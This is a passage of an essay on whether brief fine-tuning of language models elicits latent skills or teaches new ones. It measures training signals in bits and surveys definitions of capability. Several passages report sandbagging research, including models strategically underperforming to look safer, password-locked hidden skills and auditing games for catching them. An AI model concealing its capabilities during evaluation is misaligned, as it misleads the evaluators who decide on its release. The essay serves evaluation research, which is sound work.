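# How much a training signal tells a model when retraining is used to reveal a skill

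## Why evaluators retrain a model that does not do something

A retraining test is a short period of extra training that evaluators give an AI model to find out whether it could already do something it does not do by default. Evaluators mostly run these tests on language models, which are programs that generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, and one is picked. Evaluators reason that if a skill appears after very little training, the model probably had it beforehand. Whether that follows depends on how much the training could have taught the model.

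Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, ran what amounts to such a test on Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba. They gave it 256 problems from the AIME and the HMMT, two American mathematics competitions for school students. With twenty worked solutions to other problems in its prompt, the model got 5.38% of its attempts right. After they trained it on those same twenty solutions for fifty steps, the rate roughly tripled to 17.10%. The trained model still failed most attempts, but it did better than a specialised maths model more than twice its size, which got 11.72% right.

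Retraining can give a model a skill it lacked, such as some mathematics, or bring out a skill it already had but was not using. The first is usually called teaching and the second elicitation.

Du and colleagues lean towards elicitation. They reason that twenty examples are unlikely to convey much new factual knowledge, so the change must lie in how the model approaches problems. In one of their checks, fifty solutions that ended in a wrong answer helped about as much as fifty correct ones (21.21% against 19.29%), which supports this view because the model is very unlikely to have been learning the answers. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, make the same argument from a larger gain. Their model reached 57.1% on AIME problems after training on 817 worked solutions, while earlier models trained on about a hundred times as much data reached 6.5%. They conclude that the model had already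 learned the mathematics in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text.

The teaching account is harder to dismiss than this suggests. The solutions in Du and colleagues' experiment averaged between 3,400 and 3,800 tokens, so twenty of them total roughly 70,000 tokens. They came from QwQ-32B-Preview, which specialises in long step-by-step reasoning, and a model can also learn a way of approaching problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares a small maths model with a version trained on a stronger model's solutions, and concludes that such solutions introduce new reasoning patterns and extend the smaller model's abilities beyond their earlier limits.

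Two further results in Du and colleagues' paper are hard to fit into a simple explanation. Training on fifty solutions by experienced human problem-solvers left the model at around 5%, which is odd if training only had to bring out mathematics the model already knew. The researchers suspect that the problem-solvers' styles varied too much. And the training that worked on the 32-billion-parameter model did not work on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, which may have lacked the mathematics or may just learn less from twenty examples.

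Scores alone cannot show whether a skill is hidden or missing. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) notes that both cases can start from exactly the same score, and that more training data can raise the score in both.

### Why the answer matters

Which account is right matters to people who test models for dangerous skills, such as helping with weapons or breaking into computer systems, before a developer decides whether to release them. Someone building a maths tutor does not need to care which is right.

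*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes a model's skills (roughly, what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). The essay treats a capability evaluation as a way to find an upper bound on the model's score on some risk in a particular deployment. A low test score gives such a bound only if the model lacks the skill. If the model has the skill but tends not to show it under test conditions, a differently worded request or an unfamiliar setting may bring it out later.

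A model may fail to show a skill it has for mundane reasons. Earlier training may have left it averse to anything harmful, or it may imitate how an ordinary person would answer instead of using its full ability. A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms to look safer than it is. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) reports that people have drawn latent skills out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

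The resources needed to obtain a skill also matter. Donoway and colleagues argue that someone with few resources may be able to unlock a latent skill with little data and computing power, whereas a skill that needs teaching presents a higher and more predictable barrier. In the experiments in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance that full fine-tuning adds, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it.

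If twenty examples are enough to get a skill from a model, a would-be misuser does not need to know whether they elicit the skill or teach it. But the distinction matters if only an expert can write the examples. The need for an expert is then itself a barrier, and some of the skill the retrained model shows may have come from the expert.

### How a retraining test runs

Before retraining, the evaluator measures how often the model shows the behaviour, using the best available prompts and enough attempts to get a stable rate. Du and colleagues, for instance, ran every problem 64 times.

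Next the evaluator picks a training signal. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in the models here) that determine the probabilities it computes. Pretraining has already set those weights, and a retraining test adjusts them a little further. The signal is the information that steers the adjustment, and it usually takes one of two forms.

In supervised fine-tuning, the signal is a set of demonstrations, which are worked examples of the wanted behaviour that the model learns to imitate. The training program computes the probability the model gave to each token of a demonstration and adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable. Du et al. and Ye et al. both trained their models this way.

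Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Often the score is a sparse reward, a single mark of right or wrong for the whole attempt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tried both demonstrations and rewards on models whose skills they had hidden behind a password. In each of the fifty rounds of one reward-based scheme, the model attempted 640 problems, and the program kept the 64 best attempts and trained the model on them as if they were demonstrations. The model can start to improve this way only if some of its attempts are good. Models that started from very poor attempts learned slowly or not at all.

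The retraining has to be limited. With enough training, an evaluator could teach the model many new skills, so success would not be evidence that the model already had the skill. Researchers have limited it by using few examples, few training steps or few adjustable weights.

After the retraining, the evaluator tests the model again on held-out problems, which were not used in the training. A model trained repeatedly on a few solutions may be able to reproduce them word for word, and a high score on those same problems would show only that. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore set aside 30% of each task's problems for the retraining and a separate 20% for measuring the result.

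To decide whether the model learned fast, evaluators need some expectation of how fast a model without the skill would have learned. The most direct way to get one is to give the same training to a model that lacks the skill. Kane, Jiao and colleagues built the most recent version of the procedure around such comparisons in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026). They train a model on blatant examples of a suspect behaviour, typically for 100 steps, and let the training change only a fraction of the adjustable weights. Every few steps, they test the model on held-out prompts. They then repeat the procedure with other models or other behaviours.

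One of the models Kane and colleagues tested was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier automated search had found prompts that led it to claim it had run code when it had not, but none that led it to lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. They trained the model towards each of these three behaviours. With 5% of the adjustable weights free to change, it reached 64% of its full-training level for the false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviours. They also compared three models on one behaviour, expressing apparent distress. Google's Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to do this in long conversations, came close to its full-training level with 15–25% of the weights free to change, while the other two models, which were of similar size, did not.

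The results depended heavily on how many weights were trained. With too few, no model learned anything, and with too many, the models that had the behaviour became hard to tell apart from those that lacked it. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a real case. They also tested only behaviours that the models could all produce but had different tendencies to show, so the results are about disposition. A missing skill is harder to test for, because a comparison model that lacks the skill may well differ from the tested model in other ways that affect how fast it learns.

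### Counting in bits

Behind the comparison of speeds lies a more exact question: how much could the training signal have told the model at all? Information theory has a unit for this. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. More generally, if an event had probability *p* of happening, its surprise when it does happen is

−log₂ *p* bits.

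A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, so that result carries −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. An event with one chance in 1,024 carries 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, and is as surprising as ten heads in a row. An event that was certain carries 0 bits. The bits from independent events add up, because their probabilities multiply and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

A language model assigns a probability to every next token, so the formula applies directly to a demonstration: take −log₂ *p* for each token and add up the results. Donoway and colleagues point out that this sum has two other meanings. It is the length of the message, in bits, that someone would need to transmit the demonstration to a person who had the same model and used its predictions as the code. And it is the loss, the quantity that supervised fine-tuning tries to reduce. (Training software generally works with natural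 logarithms, and dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts the figure to bits.)

The number of bits a model gets from a text depends on both the text and the model. The same correct line of working gives one bit to a model that had assigned it a probability of 1/2 and ten bits to a model that had assigned it a probability of 1/1,024.

### When the signal contains the answer

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to work out which of several models were concealing skills. For each task, the team fine-tuned the model on a single demonstration, a transcript of a stronger model getting the task right. This restored the performance of the models that were concealing skills, but it sometimes improved the other models too. One of those gained ten percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, and the team continued to suspect it.

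Tic-tac-toe was the extreme case. After training on one game, most of the models, including the honest ones, scored nearly 100%. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed every time by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Testing on fresh games did not rule this out, because every fresh game had the same solution as the training example.

According to *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), imitation training always includes information about the correct response in the weight updates, while training on rewards does not always do this. This is a large part of why demonstrations work so well, but it also means that a skill that appears after training may have come from the demonstrations. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from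 2019, could probably learn to do that, so success would reveal almost nothing about what the model could do before training. An evaluator can make the training tasks less like the test tasks, but a model might then withhold its skill only on the test tasks, where the retraining would not affect its behavior.

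## Having a skill and being quick to learn it

A model may show a skill with no help, have it without showing it, or lack it but be able to learn it fast. People use "capable" for all three, and published definitions differ on which of them count.

Aristotle drew this distinction in *On the Soul*, where he describes three senses in which someone can be "a knower". Every human is one in the first sense, because humans can learn. A person who has studied grammar is one in a stronger sense, because they can use that knowledge whenever they like unless something outside them prevents it. A person who is using it is a knower in the fullest sense. Instruction takes people from being able to learn grammar to knowing it. Going from knowing it to using it is a different sort of change, and Aristotle thought that whatever produces it "ought not to be called teaching but something else". Language model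 researchers call it elicitation. Aristotle also noted that the two kinds of potential have no separate names, so we say that both a boy and an adult may become a general.

His account fits models imperfectly. He argued that building a house does not alter the builder, but retraining alters a model's weights whether it elicits a skill or teaches one. A change in the weights therefore doesn't show which of the two happened.

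The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a survey of how philosophers have tried to define ability, describes a crystal glass that would turn to steel just before anything struck it. The glass is fragile, but hitting it would suggest otherwise, because the test would remove the fragility. A retraining test can go wrong in the opposite way, by giving the model the skill the evaluator was looking for.

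The survey also separates general from specific ability. A trained tennis player with no racket or ball has the general ability to serve but not the specific one. A model that has a skill but has not received a prompt that brings it out is in much the same position. A beginner who could learn to serve well within a week has neither ability.

### What counts as having a skill

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. For example, if the task is translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot include a French–English dictionary.

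Those two prompts differ greatly in how much information they give about French. A model that knows no French and guesses evenly among 10,000 English words would get log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits from each dictionary entry, and so about 133,000 bits from 10,000 entries. The request to imitate a translator contains nothing about what any French word means. Many prompts fall in between, such as one with five translated words as examples, and Greenblatt and colleagues do not give a threshold. They also point out that showing a model lacks a skill is hard under this definition, because an untried prompt might work.

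Their definition deliberately excludes skills that easy fine-tuning could bring out but no reasonable prompt can. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which describes the code-writing model Codex, includes them. It gives only sufficient conditions for a model to be capable of a task. One is that someone can get the model to perform the task by prompt engineering, "model surgery", fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, or some other technique "which harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new ...". The other is that the model can do another task that requires the first.

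The clause about latent capabilities makes this definition hard to use in a retraining test, because an evaluator would already have to know whether the training elicited the skill or taught it. Without the clause, only the limit on data remains, and that excludes very little. Even a set a hundred times as large as Ye and colleagues' 817 worked solutions would be tiny compared with the pretraining data.

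The Codex researchers needed the definition to say when a model is misaligned, that is, when it gives a worse answer than it could while being able to tell what the user wants. Codex wrote buggier code after a prompt containing subtle bugs than after one containing good code, which showed that it could do better. To show that it could also tell what the user wanted, the researchers added an instruction to write correct code and assumed, without doing the fine-tuning, that Codex could easily be fine-tuned to detect that instruction.

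Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, follow the Codex definition but measure speed against a different baseline. They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a change of prompt or fine-tuning on a little data. They call the definition provisional.

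The paper's purpose is to separate systems that competently pursue the wrong goal from systems that have simply broken, and a rough notion of capability is enough for that. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When researchers paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that bot skilfully around the obstacles and lost points all the way. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck.

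Learning a task from scratch is a baseline that is too easy to beat in a retraining test, because a language model that starts from scratch must also learn language. A pretrained model would probably beat that baseline on almost any task that people can explain in words, including tasks it had never encountered. Shah and colleagues' definition therefore puts a hidden skill and a quickly learned one in the same category.

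*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has a much stricter definition. A capability is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Taken literally, this would mean retraining can never reveal a skill that prompting and steering missed.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the philosophical idea that someone can do a thing if they would succeed if they tried. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience and do not claim that models have intentions.

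They also offer a behavioural test for it, in which the output should change when someone changes the part of the input that matters to the task, and stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model will still answer 57 if the question becomes 24 + 34, so it was not adding.

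An evaluator can apply the same test to the dictionary prompt by replacing the entry for *chien* with "cat" and asking the model to translate *chien*. The French word and the question are unchanged, so a model translating from its own knowledge should still answer "dog", and that answer would show that it knows the word. The answer "cat" would be inconclusive, because the model may know no French and be relying on the dictionary, or it may know the word and follow the prompt anyway.

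Harding and Sharadin take a position on fine-tuning between the generous definitions and the strict one. They argue that fine-tuning produces a new model, because tuning an old model is not different in kind from training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. The original model therefore couldn't necessarily do everything the tuned one can. But if the tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability.

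Quick learning seems best treated as possible evidence that a model already had a skill. An evaluator observes how fast the model learns and wants to know whether it had the skill before retraining. A definition that treats learning quickly and having the skill as the same thing drops that question without answering it.

Harding and Sharadin's account has trouble with a model that no prompt can get to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a human case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer: a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets would take one if they chose to, but cannot bring themselves to choose it. Harding and Sharadin consider a model trained against hate speech until no prompt would make it attempt any. They think most people would say that this model had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Retraining would be useful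 here because it might make the model try without adding to its skill.

### What a model can practically reach

Language models give at least a little probability to every possible sequence of tokens, so if any chance of success were enough for having a skill, every model would have every skill that text can express. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the problem with an imaginary program that picks each token at random. It could produce any answer a language model could, yet it has almost no real abilities.

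Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest asking instead which behaviours a model can produce in practice, with limited sampling, search and training and without moving too far from the original model. They call this set of behaviours the model's *accessible support*. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours within the set more reliable, and as capability creation if it changes the set. Capability creation is close to what others call teaching. They argue for this distinction but report no experiments.

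They divide the possible cases into four regimes. In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the model already produces the behaviour stably, and training makes it steadier. Much training in following instructions or keeping to a format may be like this. In *tail reweighting*, the behaviour is rare on a single attempt but appears over many, and training makes it common. Test scores can rise sharply as a result, so this regime is easy to mistake for the creation of a new skill.

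*Barrier-crossing discovery* involves behaviours that the model can reach only through a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Ordinary sampling rarely completes the series, so training also needs something like search, rewards for partial progress, or tools. In the *unsupported* regime, the model gives the behaviour zero probability, and neither imitation nor reward can teach it without new information from outside. Language models never give any output a probability of exactly zero, so strictly speaking none of their behaviours fall in this regime. It makes more sense as a limit that very improbable behaviours approach.

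Li and Liu use the regimes to argue that neither demonstrations nor rewards inherently elicit or teach a skill. If the demonstrations are the model's own best attempts, selected by a checker, training mainly makes existing behaviour more common. If a stronger model wrote them, they may contain behaviour that the model being trained would never have produced. Comparing demonstrations with rewards therefore means little unless the researchers say where the demonstrations came from.

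Rewards are just as ambiguous. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and when the penalty is strong, rewards mostly rescale the probabilities of responses the model could already give. Training that combines rewards with search or with feedback from an environment can go beyond those responses. Li and Liu are right that a method's name does not tell us what the training did. Their alternative is harder to apply, though, because they offer no standard way to measure accessible support and say that the concept is not meant to have a unique estimator.

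Its boundary also moves with the budget. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a thousand, and the attempts are independent. With a pass rate of *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For *p* = 1/1,000, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% in one attempt, about 10% in a hundred, 63% in a thousand and over 99.99% in ten thousand. An evaluator who samples once will almost certainly conclude that the model can't produce the solution, while one who samples the same model ten thousand times will almost certainly find it.

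A large budget can also make luck look like skill. A model guessing at random on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 94% chance of choosing the right answer at least once in ten attempts. The philosopher Anthony Kenny made the same point about people with the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime but still lacks the ability to hit it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) addresses this with two thresholds for the probability of success. Below the lower threshold, which is very small, success is practically impossible. Above the higher one, the model can reliably solve the task. Between the two, results vary a great deal from attempt to attempt.

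A pass rate of one in a thousand would normally fall between the two thresholds. The solution is accessible on Li and Liu's account if the budget allows a few thousand attempts, but the model is not yet capable on the two-threshold account. These descriptions are compatible, and an evaluator can avoid the dispute by reporting the pass rate and the number of attempts.

### Three hard cases

A model might translate an unfamiliar language passably when its prompt includes a grammar book and word list for that language. By Greenblatt and colleagues' standard, the model does not possess the skill, because the prompt is unreasonable for the same reason as the dictionary. By Shah and colleagues' standard, it does, because changing the prompt counts as tuning and this change works far faster than learning from scratch. The Codex definition gives no clear answer, because the answer depends on whether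 the book draws on something latent in the model or adds something new.

Li and Liu's framework handles the case better than most because it applies to the model's behaviour given a particular prompt. Translation can be within reach only when the book is in the prompt. They also count incorporating new information as one way of creating a capability.

However, the result also depends on the model, since a weaker one given the same book might not be able to translate. The model already had the ability to learn a language by reading about it, which is a real ability but different from knowing the language. It is like the boy who may become a general, except that the learning does not last, and the model can no longer translate once the book is removed from the prompt.

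The second case is a model that has every component of a skill but has never combined them. Under the Codex definition, a model that can do a whole task can also do everything the task requires, but the reverse doesn't follow. Whether the model can reach the combined skill depends heavily on how reliably it does each part. If a task has ten independent steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,024 attempts, which puts the skill in the tail. If it gets each step right one time in ten, it succeeds about once in ten billion attempts, and ordinary sampling will practically never show a success.

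If a program checks each step separately, keeps the correct ones and retries only the next, the model needs on average ten tries for each of the ten steps, or a hundred in all, instead of ten billion full attempts. This is how search can cross what Li and Liu call a barrier. But the program has to recognise correct steps, and in doing so it supplies the information about which steps are correct. It is therefore not obvious that the search merely found a skill the model already had.

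Training on the components can also produce a sudden jump. If the success rate on each of the ten steps rises from 50% to 90%, success on the whole task goes from 0.1% to about 35%. This would look like a new skill to someone who tested only the whole task, although the model had become more reliable at steps it could already do.

In other versions of this case, the model can reliably perform each component but doesn't know what order to use them in. Ten components have 3,628,800 possible orders, so specifying the right one takes at most about 22 bits, which fits in a short hint. If the model could not have worked out the order itself, even that little information can teach it the skill.

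In the third case, a model has a thousand rival habits, all about equally likely, and training picks one, which takes about 10 bits. On Li and Liu's account this is tail reweighting, and therefore elicitation, because every habit was already there. That seems right if the choice depends on what the user wants. For example, a model that can write in a thousand styles does not learn to write when a user asks for one of them.

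If the problem determines which method is correct, it seems wrong to say that a model already had the skill when training had to supply the 10 bits that pick one method out of a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar example from Kenny. Anyone can pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but nobody can pick a red one on request. A model may likewise be able to produce each of a thousand methods without being able to tell which one solves a given problem. If choosing the method is the hard part, the 10 bits contain much of the skill. An evaluator would need to check whether the model can choose correctly on new problems that require a different method.

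### What the evaluator wants to find out

Ordinary claims about ability also depend on what the speaker wants to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, whose bike has been stolen. She can ride a bike if the question is about her, but not if the question is whether she could cycle somewhere today. The entry also raises the doubt that this can be taken too far, since it is odd to think that Jane's own powers depend on the interests of whoever is talking about her. The same caution applies to models, because the purpose of an evaluation determines which question to ask but does not change what the model could do before the test.

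Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes that evaluators often pursue with the same techniques. One, *human-bounding elicitation*, sets an upper limit on what human adversaries could get from a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. The limit holds if the testers standing in for the adversaries are at least as capable as them. For instance, a hundred full-time contractors would probably outnumber and outperform the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model.

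When the concern is misuse, teaching a model a skill with little training is as dangerous as eliciting one it already has. The danger depends on whether the adversary has the examples, computing power and access needed. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their prompt-based definition covers misuse by people who can only send prompts to a model. It misses skills that easy fine-tuning would unlock for people who can change the weights. An evaluation of a model with public weights therefore has to count skills the model can learn quickly.

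It also has to allow for better training methods in the future. Redwood Research points out that these methods may improve greatly after a release, and that no team of testers can substitute for the whole research community. A skill that is hard to teach when the weights are released may be easy to teach a few years later.

*Generalization-bounding elicitation* sets an upper limit on what the model itself might do if something it encounters in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour. The skills the model already has matter most here, since nobody is retraining it during deployment. But the grammar book shows that a model can sometimes learn a skill from its prompt, so an evaluator should also consider what the model could learn from the documents and tools available to it. An overestimate is acceptable in either kind of evaluation, because the aim is an upper limit. If retraining teaches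 the model a little, the developer may be more cautious than necessary, but the limit still holds.

Judging whether a model withheld a skill is different, because overestimating what it could already do can lead to a false accusation. Taylor and colleagues' team continued to suspect an honest model after a single demonstration improved its score. A model that acquired the skill during the test was not withholding it, however little training it needed.

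## How much a demonstration can tell a model

The information in a demonstration is the sum of −log₂ *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model being trained on it assigns to each token. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) use the same measure in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* and point out that it does not depend on where the text came from.

If a model typically gives the right next token a probability of one half, each token carries about 1 bit, so a 500-token solution carries about 500 bits. A model that could nearly have written the solution itself might average 0.2 bits per token and get 100 bits from the same text. A model unfamiliar with the notation might average 4 bits per token and get 2,000 bits.

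Most other training signals carry far less information. The letter of the correct option in a four-option question carries at most 2 bits, and a mark of right or wrong at most 1. One 500-token solution can therefore carry as much as 250 answer letters. The 1-bit and 2-bit limits hold on average, for a model whose probabilities match how often each answer comes up. A single answer can carry more if the model was confident in a wrong one.

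Repeating demonstrations does not increase the total information they give a model. Ye and colleagues trained their model on the same set fifteen times, which gave it more chances to learn the solutions but no new solutions. Similar demonstrations also provide less information together than the sum of what each would provide alone, because a model trained on the first few can predict the layout of the rest. Excess description length, Donoway and colleagues' measure of what a model absorbs, is based on how losses fall during training.

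### Wording, format and chance

The 500 bits are an upper limit on what the model could learn about the task, and it would probably learn much less. Inserting a random 100-digit number into the solution would raise its surprise by about 332 bits (log₂ 10, or about 3.32, per digit) without adding any mathematics.

Ordinary solutions contain milder versions of the same thing. The writer begins with "Let" or "Suppose", calls the unknown *x* or *n*, and may or may not box the final answer. The model can't predict these choices exactly, so they add to the total information in the demonstration. None of them is mathematics, though a few may raise a test score, for instance by putting the answer where the marking program looks for it.

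A model that learns by imitation can't tell the method from the wording. Morris and colleagues argue that training has to treat every token in a demonstration as equally worth copying, because nothing marks the parts that made it succeed. They tested the effect of this by limiting how much the training could change. On a set of 7,500 school word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% before training. When training could adjust only 13 parameters, demonstrations raised the score to 83% and right-or-wrong rewards raised it to 91%. With 120 parameters, demonstrations reached 84% and rewards reached 95%. Demonstrations worked best when training could adjust at least a million parameters.

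This fits the idea that imitation uses up limited room on details that don't matter, but it isn't conclusive. The demonstrations came from outside the model, and the researchers acknowledge that training on a model's own output might give different results.

### What the choice of examples adds

The count so far includes only the information in the solutions. Whoever picks the problems can also pass on information through that choice, sometimes more than the answers appear to contain.

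Suppose a hidden threshold lies in one of the 1,024 gaps between neighbouring whole numbers from 0 to 1,024. Numbers below the threshold are labelled "no" and numbers above it are labelled "yes". A learner who knows all this, but not which gap holds the threshold, is missing log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples. If the threshold lies between 618 and 619, the teacher labels 618 "no" and 619 "yes", which rules out every other gap. A learner who picks its own questions can start with 512, halve the number of remaining gaps each time, and find the threshold after 10 yes-or-no answers. A learner who receives numbers at random has to wait until both 618 and 619 have come up. This takes about 1,500 draws on average, with about 500 for the first of the two to appear and 1,000 more for the other.

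Random examples do better if an approximate answer is good enough. In *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012), the error on this kind of problem shrinks roughly as 1/*n* with *n* random examples and as 1/2ⁿ with *n* well-chosen questions, while a teacher needs only two examples.

Two yes-or-no labels normally carry at most 2 bits, but here they settle 10. A learner who assumes the numbers were picked at random gives the threshold a 1-in-1,024 chance of falling exactly between them, so the labels carry 10 bits of surprise. A learner who knows how the teacher works can predict the labels, and gets the 10 bits from the teacher's choice of numbers instead. The limits of 2 bits for an answer letter and 1 bit for a mark also fail when someone picks the questions with the answers in mind.

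Goldman and Kearns (1992) made this into a general measure in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. The *teaching dimension* of a set of possible rules is the number of labelled examples a teacher needs to single out whichever rule takes the most. For the threshold it is 2. Teacher and learner could agree beforehand that showing item 37 means "rule 37", whatever its label. To exclude this, which they call collusion, Goldman and Kearns require that any learner who sticks to rules consistent with the examples ends up with the right rule. The two numbers on either side of the threshold meet this requirement.

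The teaching dimension depends heavily on what the learner has already ruled out. Suppose the learner knows that exactly one of 1,024 items is special. The teacher can identify it with a single example, the special item with its label. If the learner hasn't ruled out that no item is special, and in fact none is, the teacher has to show all 1,024, because any item left out might be the special one. Goldman and Kearns prove more generally that whenever a set of rules is as hard to teach as a set of its size can be, removing one particular rule leaves a set in which any rule can be taught with a single example.

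Training can therefore teach a learner a skill it lacked, even when the learning is very fast. Two examples taught the threshold learner where the threshold was, and so how to label every number correctly. It already knew that the rule was a threshold, which was most of what it needed to know, and a language model usually brings a great deal of general knowledge to a retraining test too. But if the evaluator wanted to know whether the learner could label the numbers correctly before training, the answer is no.

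### Eight hundred solutions, or a thousand

Two of the best-known claims that a little training reveals a hidden skill rest on small sets of long solutions from early 2025.

Ye and colleagues' LIMO set had 817 examples in its first version and 800 in the revised one. Training on the revised set raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME problems from 16.5% to 63.3%. Three reasoning models wrote the solutions: DeepSeek R1, a smaller model trained on R1's output, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Ye and colleagues give a maximum length of 16,384 tokens but no average.

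In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 questions with solutions by Google's experimental Gemini Thinking model. The set has 4.7 million tokens, or about 4,700 per example, and training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Only 53.6% of the solutions passed a check for correctness, so the model probably learned a way of working from them more than it learned right answers.

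Both teams think the skill was mostly there already. Muennighoff and colleagues say the model learned to reason in pretraining and the thousand examples just activate that ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats the result as revealing that reasoning is latent in the pretrained weights. This argument is part of a wider view, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that models learn nearly everything in pretraining and later training only brings it out. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) list small training sets as one of three kinds of evidence people give for the hypothesis, along with the findings that few weights need to change and that a good prompt is sometimes enough.

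A thousand examples can carry a lot of information. At 1 bit per token, their 4.7 million tokens carry 4.7 million bits, or nearly 600 kilobytes. The true rate may well be lower, but even at a fifth of a bit per token the set would carry 940,000 bits. At 1 bit per token, the twenty solutions in Du and colleagues' experiment carry up to 70,000 bits, while picking one method out of a thousand takes about 10.

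Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated roughly how much information must be added to a pretrained model for it to do a task well. They looked for the shortest program that could reach a given score using the model, leaving the model itself and standard software out of the program's length. One kind of program contains training examples compressed using the model's own predictions, so their compressed size is essentially a measure of how poorly the model predicted them. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, and programs as short as 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) performed strongly on some of them. The models and tests were not those of *s1*, but a ceiling of 4.7 million bits seems to leave plenty of room for teaching.

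Vergara-Browne and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that because 151 kilobytes is tiny, most of the information needed for these tasks must already be in the pretrained model. They seem right about the proportion, but a model can lack a skill because it is missing a small share of what the skill requires. They also decline to say how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as superficial, and they found that pretrained models often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to get the best scores. Critics of the hypothesis had already objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving over a lot of fine-tuning, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning only surfaces a skill the model already has.

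The choice of examples may have contributed too. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and dropped those that a small maths model could solve within four attempts. From the rest, they kept the 2,125 that a stronger model solved only one to three times in 32 attempts. They then scored the solutions on length and on how often words such as "verify", "perhaps" and "therefore" appeared, and kept the top 800.

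The choice of 800 problems out of ten million can also convey at most about 12,000 bits, which is small compared with the limit for the text of the solutions. Still, the selection favoured a way of working that was long, tentative and full of checks. Selection also mattered for *s1*, where training on a random thousand examples gave worse results than training on the chosen thousand.

Larger datasets from other sources helped less than the 800 chosen examples. When Ye and colleagues trained the same model on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a large public collection, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. Training it instead on 114,000 examples with solutions by DeepSeek R1 raised the score to 50.2%. This may mean that the model needed only a little training of the right kind, or that the 800 examples were better teaching material. Either way, the number of examples in a dataset is a poor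 guide to how much it will improve a model.

A comparison between two models is better evidence for the latent-skill view. Ye and colleagues gave the same examples to Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an earlier model with the same architecture and number of parameters but weaker pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. It scored 9.2%, compared with 63.3% for the newer model, even though the solutions were probably harder for the older model to predict, in which case they supplied it with more bits.

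The demonstrations were not enough by themselves, so the newer model must already have had something essential. It may have had the whole skill, or it may have had the mathematics and learned from the demonstrations the habit of working at length and checking each step. Another experiment in the same paper gives some support to the second reading. Models were trained on solutions to 500 problems, at five grades of quality. Those trained on the best grade scored about 15 percentage points higher on AIME problems than those trained on the worst, so the solutions provided more than a signal to start reasoning. But a clearer example might also be better at eliciting a skill the model already has, and the experiment doesn't rule that out.

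### Who writes the demonstrations

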